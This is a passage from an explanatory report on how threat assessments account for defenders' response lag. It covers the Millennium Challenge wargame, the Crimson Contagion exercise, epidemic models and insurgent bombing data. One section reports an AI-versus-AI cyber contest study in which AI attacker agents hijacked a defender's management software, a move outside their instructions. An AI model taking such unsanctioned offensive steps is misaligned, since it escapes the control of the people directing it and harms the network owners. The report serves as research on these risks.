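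The exercise's controllers filtered blue's true positions out of the screens Van Riper used to follow his own units, according to his memo to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). Van Riper hid plans even from the retired ambassador who played his country's leader. The ambassador also hid objectives from Van Riper, who confirmed this from the ambassador's notes at the end. The Pentagon released part of the memo only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

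Blue opened with an ultimatum that red's leaders could not accept, so Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, ships and aircraft while speedboats full of explosives attacked. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

Blue had some warning from an intelligence assessment dated 15 July, which interpreted red's flights as training for a near-simultaneous strike on an important ship. The response lag had begun, but when red rehearsed on 26 July with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, Van Riper saw no reaction. An analyst who asked only whether blue had the sensors to spot such preparations would have missed blue's failure to respond.

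Kernan then ordered control to refloat the ships because real troops were waiting at their bases and had only a 36-hour window for their part of the exercise. Van Riper's memo differs slightly. It says control recorded four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, after working backwards from the number blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer had judged the losses to be far heavier. The simulation turned out to have wrongly prevented blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the officer removed all the hits from those missiles, the count fell by just one cruiser, so red's success did not depend on the error.

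After the reset, blue applied what it had learned and fought off later attacks, according to Zenko. Nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from defenders learning and how much from the restrictions placed on red at the same time. Control forbade red to fire on blue's transport aircraft and told it to place air defences in the open, where blue could destroy them. From 29 July, the exercise director sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. When blue could not assemble enough forces to capture four islands, control had red surrender two of them.

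Control's assumptions also favoured blue in less visible ways. Van Riper calculated that blue had fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy would have owned, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. His red forces used couriers and signal lights so that blue could not intercept their messages, but control staff assumed that once blue had destroyed red's main communications, red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which blue could intercept. They dropped the assumption only after detailed briefings on how red worked.

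Van Riper stepped down as red's commander after six days, and his complaints soon reached the press. His superiors denied that anyone had rigged the game. In a briefing quoted in *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), Kernan told reporters that the exercise was "first and foremost" an experiment and said he regretted the words "free play". The command later acknowledged in its final report that the exercise's controllers had restricted red until the outcome was scripted, which guaranteed a blue victory.

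Restarting the game was defensible, since stopping after one battle would have left everything else untested. But the command was wrong to treat the restarted game as evidence that its ideas worked. Anderson, who served on the red team, and Dilegge wrote that control had promised to include the earlier results in the analysis but never did. Bell, who had lost the fleet, learned more from the first result than his superiors did. He called it a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

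### Crimson Contagion

In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises on pandemic influenza. A presentation by the City of Chicago (2019) lists an internal discussion in January, a regional one in April, a seminar for federal agencies in May and a four-day functional exercise in August. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their normal duties in response to invented events. In the scenario, a strain of bird flu, H7N9, had begun to spread between people. Twelve states took part, according to *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise*, an account by IEM, the contractor that supplied the invented case data.

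In the scenario, travellers carried the virus from China, and 110 million Americans were expected to fall ill and 586,000 to die. These totals were part of the scenario, so they don't measure how well the officials performed. The useful results are in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020), where officials reported that the federal government lacked sufficient sources of funding for a severe influenza pandemic. Federal plans also did not set out how the government would organise itself when HHS was in charge.

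During the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise, agencies competed over who was leading the response, and states and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment was available, according to Pulse Uganda's reprint of the New York Times story *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. But HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) records that conference calls helped federal and state officials coordinate what they told the public.

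The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came in January 2020, five months after the exercise ended. The vice president took over leadership of the federal response from the health secretary in late February, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over much of the coordination in March. Congress passed emergency funding in early March. States competed with one another for masks and ventilators. Officials had met very similar problems in the exercise. HuffPost, drawing on the same New York Times investigation, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

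The timing was also similar. In the scenario, the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days after the first American case, according to Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020), and in 2020 it took 51 days. The match was luck, because the designers had chosen a different virus. COVID-19 eventually killed more than a million Americans, about twice the number in the scenario. The organisational findings carried over to the real pandemic because they described how the government already worked in 2019. A careful reader of the plans and budget rules could have found some of the same gaps without an exercise, but the people who would have to work around them might not have noticed.

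Five months was also very little time to change budgets and federal plans. An analyst who expects a government to fix the problems an exercise reveals should include the time needed for such changes in the response lag.

### Why a wargame gives no probabilities

If only one game is played and red wins, the result rules out very little, because even a red team with a 5% chance of winning would sometimes win. If red wins ten games out of ten, its chance of winning is probably much higher than 5%, since a team with a 74% chance would win all ten only about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that the games are independent and that the players, rules and situation resemble the real ones.

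Those assumptions rarely hold. Kernan picked Van Riper partly because he thought him devious, and Van Riper already strongly doubted the ideas being tested. A more conventional officer might have waited for the invasion. The players in Dark Winter were prominent Americans, several of whom had retired from the jobs that would matter in a crisis. Repeating a game with the same people doesn't help much either, because they remember the previous game.

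Control's rules can affect a wargame's outcome more than the players' decisions do. Van Riper had seen this the year before Millennium Challenge, when control in another game told him that blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but control had assumed that future sensors would find them. Repeating the game with the same control team would have produced the same result every time.

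Wargame designers accept much of this criticism. Anderson and Dilegge advise sponsors never to claim that a single game has validated anything, although they think a series can discredit a truly bad idea. They also say that the people who invented a concept should not run the game or write the analysis. In their view, a major game should be part of a programme lasting at least a year, with smaller games beforehand to expose problems. Millennium Challenge had such rehearsals, including one with Van Riper as red, but its organisers ignored the results.

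These rules would reduce bias and supply more runs, but they would not make the players a fair sample of future attackers. Designers also cannot remove human judgement. Yanoschik (2011), in *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication*, notes that people sometimes have to override a simulation that produces an unreasonable outcome. An override is easier to trust if control records both the original result and the reason for changing it. Readers can then judge the change, as they can with the retired naval officer's revised count of ships.

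A single game can still show that a move deserves attention. Before Millennium Challenge, an analyst using a defender-attacker-defender model might have left a combined missile and speedboat attack out of the attacker's options. Afterwards, once engineers had checked that the attack could work outside the simulation, the analyst could add it and calculate which protection would reduce the damage most.

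Games are less useful for measuring response lag. Dark Winter simulated 13 days in two, and its players didn't have to deliver any vaccine. They could discover that they disagreed about who should get it, but not how long distributing it would take.

### AI as the subject and as the player

People also use wargames to think about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Players take the parts of governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. The organisers of Dark Winter could argue about records of past smallpox outbreaks, but there are no such records for AI systems that don't exist yet. The beliefs of an AI wargame's organisers about what these systems could do therefore influence the result even more.

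Researchers can also let AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps, play both sides. Agents can play far more often than generals can, and on a simulated computer network the software determines whether a break-in succeeds. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 such contests on two networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military organisation. The defender had 30 minutes to strengthen passwords and firewalls before the attacker entered. The attacker imitated one of five known state-backed hacking groups, and each contest lasted about six hours in total.

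| Network | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | Attacker took over 2 to 12 machines every time |
| Military | 10 | Defender won or reached a stalemate every time |

The result did not depend on which group the attacker imitated or which of two AI models defended. On the military network, though, the defenders may be only part of the reason the attackers failed. In the team's earlier study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over a military network and 4 hours for a company one, so six hours might have been too short even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of routes and were repeating the same scans. If so, the network's layout may have stopped them.

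Running the same contests without a defender would distinguish between the two explanations. In the earlier study, which made that comparison, defenders reduced attackers' success by 0 to 55%. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which supplies AI security agents, including one of the two defending models, so outside replication would be valuable.

In eight of the ten company contests, the attacker took over the software that the defender used to manage the network's machines and sent its own commands through it. The attacker's instructions had not included this move. A threat model that treated the software only as a protection would have missed the risk it added. But the same AI model attacked in every contest, so a different model or a human team might have taken another route.

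A six-hour contest can also show only quick adaptations. The defender has time to block an address or lock an account, but replacing unsafe software or redesigning a network would take a company weeks or months, and attackers could use that time to prepare new attacks.

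## How do epidemic models include the response, and how well have they done?

An epidemic model can estimate how many people fall ill while officials argue about vaccine, which Dark Winter could not measure. It simulates the disease and the response day by day, so it can estimate how many extra cases a slower response causes.

Most such models build on the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which divides a population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who can pass it on (I) and people who have recovered or died (R). Each letter stands for a share of the population. Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

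dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover or die each day. If β is 0.5 and people stay infectious for six days on average, γ is 1/6 and each early patient infects 0.5 × 6 = 3 others. This number, β/γ, is the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, written R0.

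The number of people each patient infects falls as the disease spreads, because more of the patient's contacts have already had it. Once only a third of the population is still susceptible, each patient infects one other person and the epidemic peaks. So many people are infectious by then that the disease keeps spreading, and in the end 94% of the population has caught it. If it kills 1% of them, a city of 10 million loses about 94,000 people.

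This is still a static assessment. The number of cases changes every day, but nobody stays at home, isolates or gets a vaccine.

### Contacts that fall as deaths rise

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people react to the news. They used a version of the model with a short delay between catching the disease and becoming infectious, and divided the rate of new infections by a term that grows with the number of deaths:

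new infections = βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)^k)

where δ is the number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which people cut transmission by half, and k determines how sharply they react around that number.

In one of their examples, the population is 10 million, R0 is 3, the disease kills 1% of those infected, δc is 50 deaths a day and k is 2. The epidemic grows quickly at first. When deaths reach about 71 a day, the term in brackets equals 3 and each patient infects only one other person. In general this happens at

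δ = δc × (R0 − 1)^(1/k)

If deaths rise above that level, people avoid each other more and infections fall. If deaths drop below it, people relax and infections rise again. This produces a long plateau instead of a peak. After 100 days at 71 deaths a day, only about 7% of the population has had the disease, so almost everyone is still at risk.

Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so people who react to deaths become careful too late and stay careful after infections have started to fall. When Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay of 7 to 28 days before each death in their model, the plateau turned into waves, and longer stays produced bigger waves. If people also respond to the total number of deaths so far, which can never fall, the epidemic declines quickly after its peak.

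The researchers compared the model with deaths and Google's data on people's movements in 17 US states during the first months of COVID-19. Deaths did fall much more slowly than they had risen. Early forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which influenced US policy, had assumed the fall would mirror the rise. But the model predicted people would be most careful when deaths peaked, and in most states they started to move around more before then.

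To explain this, Weitz and colleagues added fatigue to their model, which makes people return to their usual movements as total deaths mount. With fatigue alone, infections grew until immunity stopped them. When they also assumed a lasting drop in the risk of each meeting, for example because people wore masks, the model produced a pattern like the one in nearly all the states. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because they added both features after seeing the data.

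### Isolation and tracing

Health workers can respond long before deaths alarm the public, by isolating people with symptoms. Whether this stops an outbreak depends on how much of the disease people spread before they feel ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give the reproduction number under isolation as

R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

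where ε is the effectiveness of isolation and θ is the share of infections that come from people without symptoms. With perfect isolation (ε = 1), only R0 × θ remains. The outbreak then shrinks if each person infects fewer than one other before falling ill.

| Disease | R0 | Share of infections from people without symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| SARS (Hong Kong, 2003) | 2 to 4 | under 11% |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% |
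| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30 to 50% |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% |

SARS has an R0 of 3, and if isolation is 90% effective, each patient infects at most 0.6 others and the outbreak dies out. Smallpox has an R0 of 5, and 20% of its transmission happens before or without symptoms (θ). With the same isolation, each smallpox patient still infects 1.4 others, and the outbreak keeps growing unless health workers also trace and quarantine contacts. Influenza and HIV are much harder to control this way because people infect many others before anyone knows they are ill.

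Response lag enters this formula through θ. If a patient waits two days before going to hospital, the infections they cause in those two days count among those that isolation cannot prevent. Many SARS patients in Hong Kong waited at least that long, although the delays shortened during the outbreak as officials urged people to report symptoms early.

The formula also assumes that somebody has noticed the outbreak. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated a response with contact tracing, quarantine and school closures. For an R0 below 1.5, the response failed to contain the outbreak less than 10% of the time, mostly because nobody detected the escape. Containment almost always worked when detection was timely.

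### Vaccination with a queue

In 2002, the CDC's interim plan for a smallpox attack was to isolate patients, then trace and vaccinate their contacts, and to vaccinate more widely only if that failed. Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein argued that a large city should vaccinate everyone at once. In their model, vaccination protected an infected contact only within three days of exposure, so tracers had to find people in that time, which the researchers called the "race to trace". The model also limited the number of nurses, so contacts had to queue for the vaccine. As cases rose, the queue grew and more contacts were vaccinated too late.

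In the main example, an attack infects 1,000 people in a city of 10 million. Each patient would infect three others, patients can name half of their contacts, and 5,000 nurses start work on the fifth day. CIDRAP News' *Study says mass vaccination far better than targeted response in smallpox attack* (2002) gives these results:

| Response | Cases | Deaths | Length of epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass vaccination | 1,830 | 560 | 115 days |
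| Tracing, then mass vaccination after 28 days | 15,570 | 4,680 | 165 days |
| Tracing only | 367,000 | 110,000 | 350 days |

The second row represents the CDC's plan. Waiting four weeks to see whether tracing works leads to 4,120 more deaths. *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs* (2025) found a related problem in simulated outbreaks that spread between premises. Adjusting the measures along the way had benefits, but rare, far larger outbreaks outweighed them.

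The mass campaign in the first row may be too fast. *Vaccination Policy in the Large and in the Small(pox!)* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a 10-day mass campaign in its examples. To vaccinate 10 million people in that time, 5,000 nurses would each have to vaccinate 200 people a day. At 10 minutes of staff time per person, which Meltzer and colleagues assumed in their 2001 smallpox study, that would take each nurse 33 hours a day. If they worked 12-hour shifts at that pace, 5,000 nurses would need four weeks, and finishing in 10 days would take about 14,000 nurses. Mass vaccination might still be the better choice, but its advantage depends on staff the city may not have.

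### Why the smallpox models disagreed

Halloran, Longini and colleagues (2002), in *Containing bioterrorist smallpox*, viewed targeted vaccination more favourably. They simulated one to five infected terrorists mingling with a community of 2,000 people who lived in households and met at school, at day care and in the neighbourhood. Targeted vaccination always prevented more cases per dose than mass vaccination, and according to Kaplan it also did better overall if older people still had some immunity from childhood vaccination. Without that immunity, it led to about twice as many deaths as mass vaccination, compared with about 200 times as many in Kaplan's city.

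Halloran's team attributed the difference to how people mix. In Kaplan's model anyone could infect anyone, but real patients mostly infect family members and others they know. To test this explanation, Kaplan ran his own model with Halloran's inputs. The results were close, so mixing explained little of the difference. For example, when vaccination began after the 25th case, targeted vaccination led to 28 deaths per 1,000 people in Halloran's model and 34 in Kaplan's.

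The timing of vaccination explained more. In Halloran's results, the twofold difference applied only when vaccination began after 15 or 25 cases. When it began after the first case, targeted vaccination led to 12 times as many deaths as mass vaccination (10.9 per 1,000 against 0.9). Starting after 25 cases in a population of 2,000 is very late, equivalent to waiting for 125,000 cases in a city of 10 million.

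Kaplan's other explanation was population size. Tracing can only go as fast as new patients appear, so an epidemic that outpaces it keeps growing until it runs out of people to infect, and more people die in a bigger city. A mass campaign doesn't have to wait for new patients, so the number of deaths depends mainly on how many people the attack infected. This explanation is correct if tracing fails to bring the reproduction number below 1. If tracing succeeds, the outbreak dies out in a city of any size.

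The success of tracing depends largely on when patients are infectious. Kaplan's team assumed that patients infect others only during about three days before the rash appears and are then isolated. Martin Meltzer, the CDC economist who later led the Ebola projections, told CIDRAP News that patients historically caused less than 20% of their infections before the rash. If most infections happen later, isolation prevents them and tracers have more time. Meltzer considered the model sound but had not rerun it with different timing.

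Fraser and colleagues made the same objection to both Kaplan's and Halloran's models, citing a 2003 paper by Neil Ferguson and colleagues. With θ at 20% or less, Fraser's team predicted that isolation and effective tracing would readily control smallpox, even at the highest plausible R0. They used better evidence on the disease than Kaplan's team, whose model made smallpox too hard to trace. But they assumed that tracers find every contact immediately, so their model has no queue and represents the response less realistically than Kaplan's careful model of the nurses.

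Later studies mostly agree that tracing works when the attack is small and the response is fast. In Longini's later model, tracing could contain an attack that infected up to 500 people if the response began within a day or two of detecting the first case (Medical Xpress, 2006). In a 2026 model for South Korea, *Smallpox outbreak scenarios and reactive intervention protocols*, mass vaccination was essential when doctors recognised the outbreak late.

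The two strategies are less distinct in the historical record than in the models. Supporters of tracing say it eradicated smallpox with relatively few vaccinations, but Kaplan found 512 vaccinations per case in Somalia and about 5,700 in Brazil. In India, health workers vaccinated the entire population of each infected village. When smallpox reached Yugoslavia in 1972, doctors took four weeks to recognise it, and by then 150 people had caught it from earlier patients. The authorities vaccinated 20 million people and isolated about 10,000. The outbreak stopped after nine weeks with 175 cases and 35 deaths, according to *Bioterrorism as a public health threat*. This suggests that a forceful response can achieve a lot even after a late start, but it does not show which part of the response worked.

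### Assuming that the response works

Confidence in the later response also affects how much a government should prepare. Kaplan estimated that vaccinating the whole city before any attack would kill about 10 people through side effects. That is worthwhile if the probability of an attack, multiplied by the number of deaths the response would fail to prevent, exceeds 10. If the city would rely on tracing alone, a 0.009% chance of an attack would justify vaccinating everyone beforehand. If it could carry out mass vaccination immediately after an attack, the chance would have to be 1.8%, about 200 times as high.

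An analyst who simply assumes a good response can therefore talk a government out of preparing. Kaplan criticised a model by Bozzette and colleagues for this reason. It assumed that once tracing and vaccination began, each patient would infect only 0.1 others, however many people the attack had infected and however few vaccinators there were. According to Kaplan, the number of infections in that model is approximately

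first infections × (1 + RU) / (1 − RC)

where RU is the reproduction number before the response and RC the number after it. With 1,000 first infections and an RU of 3, an RC of 0.1 gives about 4,400 infections. A perfect response, with an RC of 0, would reduce this only to 4,000, so better tracing or more staff would appear to be worth almost nothing. But an RC of 0.9 gives 40,000. "It is dangerous to evaluate a policy by assuming it works", Kaplan concluded.

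Governments also don't always carry out their plans. The US plan of December 2002 was to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers and other responders in its first phase. By November 2004, about 40,000 had received the vaccine.

### Projections and forecasts

The whole Ebola epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 reported cases, far below the CDC's no-response figure of 1.4 million. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* distinguishes forecasts, which predict what will happen, from projections, which describe what would follow from different human choices. The CDC's figure was a projection that assumed no response. Because there was a response, the lower case count does not make the figure a failed forecast.

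The distinction matters more for disease than for weather. "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway," says Alessandro Vespignani, an epidemic modeller, in an article by Northeastern University (2025). But people who hear that an epidemic is coming avoid crowds and wash their hands, which changes the epidemic's course.

The size of the Ebola epidemic was especially sensitive to such changes because the disease spread slowly. *Understanding Ebola* cites a United Nations estimate that the reproduction number was about 1.4 in September 2014 and below 1 by December. At 1.4, cutting transmission by 29% is enough to stop growth, while a disease with a reproduction number of 3 requires a cut of 67%.

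However, if this defence of the CDC's projection holds, the outcome cannot show whether a no-response projection was right or wrong. Short-term forecasts are easier to test because they have to include whatever people are already doing. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* (Shaman, Yang and Kandula, 31 October 2014) still found growth in West Africa, with some evidence of slowing in Liberia. Three weeks later, *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014) reported that cases were already declining in Montserrado County, which had about half of Liberia's cases. That same month, Chowell and colleagues published a comparison subtitled "Different Models Yield Different Answers for Liberia".

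Even afterwards, researchers disagreed about how quickly the epidemic had slowed. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that the network of contacts through which the disease could spread had thinned by about 19% in both Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its reproduction numbers were above 2.3 until mid-October, much higher than the UN's 1.4. After that, they were well below 1 in Liberia but still about 1.9 in Sierra Leone. Measuring how much a response achieved requires a reliable estimate of the starting point, and the estimates for Ebola differed widely.

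In March 2020, Imperial College London's *Report 9* gave separate figures for a COVID-19 epidemic with and without a response. The figures without a response had the same purpose as the CDC's projection, and they weren't a failed forecast either, because people and governments did respond. The scenarios with a response were easier to test. According to Weitz and colleagues, the Imperial model showed that a second wave could follow if governments lifted large-scale restrictions, and this later happened in some places. But in the model, transmission fell because of measures such as lockdowns and school closures. The model did not account for people staying careful after a lockdown because they had seen how many others died.

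### What a model gets wrong without behaviour

Ceyhun Eksin and colleagues measured this kind of error in 2019, before COVID-19. They found that when people respond to the total number of cases so far, an epidemic ends up much smaller than its early growth would suggest. A model that ignores changes in behaviour can therefore match the first weeks of an outbreak and still greatly overestimate its final size.

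In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in real data. They took COVID-19 deaths from 19 US states and Washington, DC, between March and July 2020, and fitted a standard model and three versions in which transmission falls as deaths rise. In all 20 places, the standard model gave a lower R0 than the main behavioural version, typically by about 1.3. Its estimate of the share of people infected over the whole epidemic was also higher, typically by 3 percentage points and by nearly 8 in Wisconsin.

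The standard model can underestimate how infectious a disease is and still overestimate how many people catch it, because it uses one transmission rate throughout. That rate has to fit both the rapid growth in March and the slow decline in May, so it is too low for March. With a constant rate, a wave can also end only when enough people are immune, so the model needs a large number of infections to fit the decline. An assessment based on this model would understate how fast the next outbreak could grow before anyone reacts, and overstate how far it would spread afterwards.

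To check that behaviour caused the errors, the researchers generated artificial death counts from a behavioural model with a known R0. The standard model again underestimated R0 and overestimated the total, and both errors grew as the behavioural response strengthened. They also proved that, of two epidemics with the same R0, the one in which people reduce contacts cannot infect more people in total.

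The fit to real deaths is less conclusive. The behavioural versions fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places, but they had an extra parameter, which makes a good fit easier. The standard model fitted better in New York, where people changed their behaviour a great deal but deaths fell about as fast as they had risen. Pant and colleagues suggest that a very rapid response can suppress a wave so quickly that it leaves no long tail. They also left out places where deaths stayed high after the peak, even though Weitz's model predicts this pattern. The results cover only the first wave, and people who escaped it could still catch the disease later.

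Forecasting is a harder test than fitting past data. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three ways of modelling behaviour across nine cities and regions, from London to Jakarta. The first model used Google's movement data and assumed that movement would stay at its latest level. The second moved people into a cautious group as reported deaths rose, and back out as they relaxed. The third reduced transmission with a formula similar to Weitz's. Each model forecast weekly deaths for the next four weeks, and the researchers compared its errors with those of a simple forecast that repeated the latest week's number.

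| How the model includes behaviour | Median error compared with simple forecast | Share of forecasts better than simple forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 0.64 | nearly 70% |
| Movement data | 0.67 | 60% |
| Formula based on deaths | 0.83 | 58% |

The best model cut the typical error by about a third, but nearly a third of its forecasts were no better than repeating last week's number. Combining all three models worked better in most cases. The forecasts used death counts that were corrected later, so forecasts made during the pandemic would probably have had larger errors.

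The model without movement data did slightly better overall than the one that relied on it. Gozzi and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how a change in movement affects the contacts that spread a virus. In Bogotá and in Gauteng, South Africa, emergency measures reduced movement in early 2020, and the model that used movement data wrongly indicated that the epidemic was already shrinking.

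A good forecast doesn't show that a model has the right explanation. For Santiago de Chile, the movement model put R0 at 4.2 and the other two put it below 2, although all three reproduced the general course of the epidemic. None of the models could separate the effect of people's own caution from the effect of government orders. This is a serious gap for threat assessment, because a government that wants to rely on voluntary caution next time needs to know how much it helped.

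### Waiting for a vaccine

Caution slows an epidemic, but it burdens people every day and leaves most of them susceptible. In Weitz's example, about 7,100 people in a population of 10 million die during every 100 days on the plateau. A vaccine can end the need for this caution. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first countries began vaccinating the public that December. By then the disease had killed more than 200,000 people in the United States alone.

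International health bodies now aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Without a response, cases of a disease like the one in Weitz's example would double about every three and a half days and grow from one to 10 million in about 83 days (23 or 24 doublings). The disease would have spread through the population before the first dose. With the plateau, a vaccine that takes effect after 100 days instead of 330 would save about 16,000 lives. The 100-day goal is therefore valuable mainly if other measures hold the disease back in the meantime.

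Once a vaccine is ready, it also takes time to vaccinate enough people to protect a population. Li, Gozzi and Perra (2025), in *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines*, write that the first months of vaccination were slowed by logistics, too few doses, too few health workers and people who did not want the vaccine. A threat model that uses 100 days as its response lag leaves out these delays.

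People may also become less careful as soon as they hear that a vaccine is coming. Li and colleagues note that surveys disagree about whether this happened with COVID-19. Fatigue is better documented, especially in later waves, according to *Heterogeneous risk tolerance, in-groups, and epidemic waves*, but it does not affect everyone equally. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* reports that many people there were still willing to adapt their behaviour in the second year of the pandemic.

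New variants can undo part of the response even if people stay careful. If R0 is 3 and 70% of people are immune, each patient infects an average of 0.9 others and the disease declines. If a variant then appears that a third of those immune people can catch, the average rises to 1.6 and the epidemic grows again. This resembles counter-adaptation, although no attacker planned it. Defenders then face a new exposure window while they update the vaccine and distribute it again.

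## How fast have defenders adapted to bombers and hijackers?

Unlike viruses, which change by chance, insurgents and hijackers study defences and change their methods on purpose. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan left unusually detailed records of the contest between insurgents and defenders. Coalition armies logged tens of thousands of roadside bombs, and the independent website iCasualties listed coalition deaths by date, place and cause.

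### Gaps between fatal days

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, used the website's list to measure how quickly the insurgents sped up. For each province they marked the fatal days, on which at least one coalition soldier died in an attack, and counted the days between them. The gaps tended to shrink along a progress curve, a formula that engineers use to describe how factory workers speed up with practice:

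τn = τ1 × n^(−b)

Here τ1 is the first gap, τn is the nth gap and b determines how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days, the formula gives these results:

| b | 4th gap | 25th gap | Total length of the first 25 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | 100 days | 2,500 days |
| 0.5 | 50 days | 20 days | 864 days |
| 1 | 25 days | 4 days | 382 days |

In the Afghan provinces, and in Iraq before the American troop surge of 2007, the values of b were scattered around 0.5.

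Johnson and colleagues explain this number with a race between a Red Queen (the insurgents) and a Blue King (the military). The Red Queen is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The time between fatal days is inversely proportional to the insurgents' lead, so they kill more often the further ahead they are.

If the military counters every new method at once, the lead never grows and b is about 0. If it counters nothing, the lead grows by one step with each fatal day. After 25 fatal days the lead is 25 times as large, the gap is a twenty-fifth of what it was, and b is 1. Between these extremes, suppose that either side is equally likely to gain a step on each fatal day. The typical lead after n fatal days is then the square root of n, so after 25 it is 5, the gap has shrunk to a fifth, and b is 0.5.

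On this reading, the coalition was adapting in most provinces but not fast enough to keep up. The coin tosses would also explain why only nine of Iraq's 18 provinces had enough fatal days to analyse, since the military should be ahead about half the time. After the surge, the gaps in Iraq generally grew longer, which makes b negative and puts the military ahead.

### Does b measure the insurgents' lead?

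Johnson and colleagues also found that b depended closely on the first gap. Their best fit for Afghanistan was b = 0.91 × log10(τ1) − 1.25, so b is about 0 for a first gap of 24 days and about 1 for a first gap of 300 days. An officer who knew only the dates of the first two fatal days in a province could predict all the later ones. The researchers tested this on Kandahar, Kabul and Farah, fitting the line each time without data from the province they were predicting, and the predictions stayed fairly close for years.

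The link between b and the first gap could mean little more than that the provinces had similar gaps in the middle of the record. With those two numbers in the formula, every province reaches a gap of about 24 days at around the 13th gap, whatever its first gap was. A fitted line always passes through the average of its points, so if the provinces had similar averages, a line that starts higher has to fall more steeply.

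The choice of data raises another problem. *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a critique on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, points out that the published version of the study used 440 fatal bombings in Afghanistan, about 2% of the at least 21,000 bombs that troops had found or set off there. The share for Iraq was 1.4%. The study also left out attacks on civilians and on Afghan and Iraqi forces. Johnson and colleagues excluded non-fatal attacks because they happened almost every day, so the gaps between them could not shrink. This is reasonable for fitting a curve, but the gaps between fatal attacks depend on both how often insurgents attack and how often an attack kills, and a threat model needs to separate the two. Better armour would lengthen the gaps even if the number of bombs stayed the same. In a working paper later that year, *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent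 and terrorist events*, Johnson (2011) called the recent critiques fundamentally flawed.

The curve also has a simpler explanation. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, found a similar pattern among 910 terrorist groups and attributed it to recruitment. In their model, each cell always needs about the same time to prepare an attack. Attacks attract recruits, who form new cells, and more cells working at once produce more frequent attacks. The median time to the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. Part of that drop is due to selection, because most groups never reached a 12th attack and those that did may have been faster from the start.

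Their estimate of b was 1.0. If groups grow by recruiting, this means only that each attack brings in about as many recruits as the last, and their model produces this value without including any government response. If b instead measured a lead over the defender, a value of 1.0 would mean that governments around the world had countered nothing for forty years.

In a later revision, Clauset and Gleditsch objected that the Red Queen explanation is hard to test because nobody has specified which real events move either side forward. Their own explanation predicts that larger groups have shorter gaps, and they found that they did. But they had only a rough estimate of each group's maximum size, which can't show that a group grew before it sped up, and they had no count of insurgents in each Afghan province. It is safest to treat b as a description of how the violence developed, not as a measurement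 of how fast the defender adapted. It also can't give a response lag, because n counts fatal days rather than months.

### Triggers and countermeasures

Improvised bombs caused 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in all, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. Bombers set off many of the early ones by radio. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) lists the parts they used as triggers, including remote controls for toys and garage doors, car key fobs and mobile phones.

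By late 2002 the US Navy had developed the Acorn, a jammer that drowns out the signal used to set off a bomb, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. Yet the House committee writes that in 2004 coalition forces in Iraq still had little means of countering the bombs. Supplying enough jammers took longer than developing one. By November 2008 the military had sent out more than 37,000, and every American vehicle that left a base was supposed to have one. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2011 that some early models also blocked the troops' own radios, so units had to choose which to switch off.

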